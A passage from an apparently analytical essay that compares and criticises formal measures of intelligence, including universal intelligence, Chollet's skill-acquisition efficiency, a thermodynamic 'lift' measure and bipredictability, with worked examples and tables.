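A count of futures also leaves out how much computation planning takes. If each side in a game has 30 legal moves per turn, the next three moves by each side can be played in 729 million ways. A program that examines all of them and one that examines a dozen may choose the same move, reach the same position and get the same count. Takahashi and Hayashi's bits per joule would distinguish the two programs, but only if the evaluator included the energy they used for computing.

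### Measures built on success

Legg and Hutter argue that a measure of intelligence needs goals. An agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They therefore give the agent a reward, which lets an evaluator set almost any goal without having to explain it in words. Their *universal intelligence* adds up the agent's success over all computable environments:

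$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so success in an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as the same success in one with a 20-bit program.

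Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure doesn't require choosing a horizon, whereas a count of futures does. Legg and Hutter considered using a discount factor, but with γ = 0.95 an agent won't plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and any horizon is too short for some tasks. Planning five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* explains that they instead include only environments in which the total reward is bounded. The environment then determines how much a late reward is worth.

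Nobody can compute the result. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes this to the halting problem. No program can determine in general whether another program will ever stop, so none can reliably find the shortest description of an environment. One remedy is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that are quick to compute, instead of those with short programs.

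The choice of reference computer is also a problem. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* notes that switching computers changes every complexity by at most a fixed constant, and picks one. But a constant of 10 bits can change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of 1,024 or more, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. Hibbard repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using the universal machine with the fewest states. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but it is unclear why the smallest machine should give the right weights.

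Universal intelligence counts only reward, so an agent gets credit for queen sacrifices and for good guesses about coins. Slow learning lowers the score because the agent misses rewards while it learns. But the measure doesn't account for the computation that planning requires. An agent can be any rule for choosing actions, even one that no computer could carry out, and Hutter's theoretical AIXI, which gets the highest score, is such a rule.

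François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are. Chattopadhyay's *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes this as the ability to infer abstract rules and generalise from little experience. If two agents start with similar knowledge and both solve 90% of a set of puzzles, but one needed ten examples and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

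That proviso is hard to check. A language model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles in its training data, and outside evaluators usually can't tell. A count of futures doesn't require this information, but it requires other things:

| | Count of open futures | Universal intelligence | Chollet's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | None | A reward in every environment | A range of tasks |
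| Information about the agent | Its policy, for effective empowerment | Its total rewards | Its skill, earlier knowledge and practice |
| Other choices | States, actions and horizon | Reference computer | How to measure knowledge and the novelty of tasks |

The goals seem worth the effort for most evaluators, because without them an evaluator cannot tell whether an agent gave up its options for a good reason.

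### Raising the odds of rare but valid futures

Chattopadhyay's thermodynamic measure is also a theory of futures, but it doesn't count all of them. It takes a set V of outcomes that are rare without the agent and *valid*, which might mean that a sentence makes sense, a program runs or an organism survives. If these outcomes have probability δ under a passive baseline and P(V) with the agent, the agent's score is the relative increase, or *lift*:

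$$\mathcal I=\frac{P(V)-\delta}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a room has 16 doors and the valid outcome is to reach one named cell. A random walker, which serves as the baseline, succeeds one time in 16 and scores zero. An agent that always reaches the cell scores 15, and one that always avoids it scores −1. Effective empowerment couldn't distinguish these two agents. For the successful agent, log2(1 + 15) is 4 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's optimisation power for hitting one target in 16. If the valid outcome is checkmate, the queen sacrifice also raises the score.

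It can do this because the evaluator has specified what counts as success. Defining what is valid amounts to setting a goal, so the measure needs a check for each task, as a benchmark does. Chattopadhyay acknowledges that the score also depends on the baseline and that a poor baseline can inflate or suppress it, but regards these choices as conditions of measurement rather than defects.

A high lift doesn't require reliability either. An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target once in a thousand attempts has a lift of 999, while an agent that hits a one-in-a-hundred target every time has a lift of only 99.

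Chattopadhyay's main theorems connect lift to *self-simulation*, an internal model of the world that includes the agent and its own actions. Let Φ be the share of the rare valid outcomes, weighted by their baseline probability, that the simulation identifies as ones the agent could aim for. Suppose the agent can multiply the probability of those outcomes by at most α and can't make the others more likely at all. Then

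$$P(V)\le\alpha\,\delta\,\Phi+\delta(1-\Phi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathcal I\le(\alpha-1)\,\Phi.$$

With α = 101, an agent that identifies 30% of the valid outcomes can achieve a lift of at most 30. A second theorem gives a lower bound. If the agent multiplies the outcomes it has identified by at least α, and the others by at least β, its lift is at least αΦ + β(1 − Φ) − 1. An agent with α = 101, β = 0 and Φ = 0.9 therefore has a lift of at least 89.9.

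The algebra is correct, but the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. The upper bound assumes that an outcome the simulation misses can't become more likely, which is close to assuming that foresight is necessary. Both theorems concern what happens inside the simulation, and Chattopadhyay treats real-world lift separately, so a high real-world lift isn't evidence of a self-model.

A kitchen funnel can score highly without simulating anything. Suppose a marble dropped at random over a table lands in a small cup one time in a thousand, and with a funnel it lands there every time. The funnel's lift is 999, near the top of the range the paper gives for a "repeated dynamic controller" (127 to 1,023). An evaluator could treat the funnel as passive matter and include it in the baseline, which would reduce its score to zero, but the score would then depend on whether the evaluator had already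 decided that the funnel isn't an agent.

The paper also puts language models and people on the same scale:

| System | Lift |
|---|---|
| Passive matter | 0 |
| Simple feedback controller | 1 to 99 |
| GPT-5 writing prose | 6.25 × 10¹³ |
| Expert human writing prose | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Maxwell's demon | about 10³¹⁴⁶ |

(Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Its score is for one tiny reduction in the entropy of a gas, before any costs.)

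Chattopadhyay assumes the human score rather than measuring it. The calculation starts with an estimated 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences. The target is 10 million exemplary ones, 5,000 from each of 2,000 great works. Chattopadhyay assumes an expert hits this target every time, so the expert's lift is 5 × 10²¹ divided by 10 million, or 5 × 10¹⁴.

Chattopadhyay scored GPT-5 by comparing the entropy per character of 197 long samples of its prose with that of 4,341 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. The average was 0.74 bits for GPT-5 and 0.77 bits for the Gutenberg texts. Over a 100-character sentence, the difference adds up to 3 bits, so GPT-5 gets 2⁻³, or an eighth, of the human score.

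This calculation reintroduces the fault that the definition was meant to remove, because it rewards varied text regardless of its quality. The human expert's probability of success is already 1, so any text more varied than the Gutenberg average gets a probability above 1. The formula gives a probability of 2 at 0.78 bits per character, the Gutenberg median, and about 10¹²⁰ at 4.75 bits, the figure for random letters and spaces. Chattopadhyay calls the GPT-5 figure an order-of-magnitude estimate and sets a correction term to zero, but that term is the only part of the formula that could distinguish good sentences from bad ones.

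The same paper proposes a better method, scoring outputs with a trained classifier, unit tests or a proof checker. It predicts that the score would peak at moderate randomness, since very predictable text is generic and very random text is often invalid. That would be a real test of the measure, but the reported scores don't include it.

Even with good checks, the scale would not be suitable for comparing skills across tasks. Lifts multiply when choices are independent, which is why the paper gives a lift of between 2⁷ and 2¹⁰ for a controller that makes seven to ten binary choices. A coin-sorting machine that sends 49 coins in a row to the correct side would have a lift of about 2⁴⁹, or 5.6 × 10¹⁴, which is higher than the expert writer's score.

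### The shared fraction of information

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure that needs no goal. *Bipredictability* is the information that an agent's state and action carry about the next state, divided by the total entropy of all three:

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}.$$

It can't exceed ½ in any system without quantum effects. The information on top is at most H(S′), and also at most H(S) + H(A). The smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum. (In the quantum version of the measure, which has no action, two maximally entangled particles reach 1.)

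Hafez and colleagues claim that choosing actions puts the ceiling out of reach in practice. This is true if an agent keeps going and its states stay equally varied over time. If the states have entropy h, then P is at most h/(2h + H(A)), which is ⅓ when actions are as varied as states. But over a single step, an agent can reach the ceiling by acting at random, as the room with four doors shows. Let the starting state be the name of the target cell, chosen at random:

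| Agent | Reaches the target | P if the next state is the cell | P if it also includes the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes door 3 | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chooses a door at random | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Walks to the target | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always takes the next door after the target's | 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Bipredictability gives the same score to the agent that always succeeds and the one that always fails, whichever state description the evaluator chooses. With the fuller description, both score below the random agent. Bipredictability therefore has the same fault as effective empowerment when used as a test of competence.

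Hafez and colleagues mainly use P to detect changes in how an agent interacts with its environment. They first computed it for 600 simulations of a double pendulum, which has no actions, and got averages of about 0.47. They take this to confirm the ceiling, although they sampled the pendulum a thousand times a second, so each state was bound to be a good predictor of the next.

They then tested 21 trained agents that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. P averaged 0.33 in normal running. They introduced eight kinds of disturbance, such as 10% more gravity or slight noise in the agent's observations, and raised an alarm if P, or any of three related signals, moved more than three standard deviations from its normal value. This alarm caught 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for an alarm based on reward, and its typical delay was 42 time windows instead of 184.

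An early warning like this would be useful because an agent's reward may not fall until some time after something has gone wrong. But one side of the comparison had four signals and the other had only one. There were also about 700 windows after each disturbance began, so some of the alarms could have happened by chance, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for undisturbed runs. The researchers say they left five of the 21 agents out of the detection analysis, yet they report 168 trials, which is eight for each of the 21.

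To test P on language models, Hafez and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B talk to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models for 4,574 turns in total. P correlated significantly with the similarity of successive messages in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's ratings of the answers in only 15. They conclude that P mainly tracks the structure of a conversation rather than whether its content is right. P reacted every time they inserted a contradiction, an irrelevant remark or a change of topic, although a change of topic is not a mistake.

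The paper also separates agency from intelligence. A system has agency if the following conditions hold:

1. Its state doesn't fully determine its action.
2. Its action affects the next state.
3. Predicting the next state from the state and action is harder or easier than working backwards from the next state to the state and action.

To be intelligent, a system must also learn, monitor its own P and, when P indicates a problem, change what it can observe, do or bring about. Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence.

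The conclusion follows mostly from the definition, because few designers would have thought to make a system compute its own P. The claim that designers fix what an AI system can do also seems too strong for a coding agent that writes itself a new tool. The conditions for agency also give odd results. Under them, a chess program that always plays the best move is not an agent, because the position determines its action. A machine that presses buttons at random, with each button wired to its own lamp, fails only the third condition, and it becomes an agent if someone wires two of the buttons to the same lamp.
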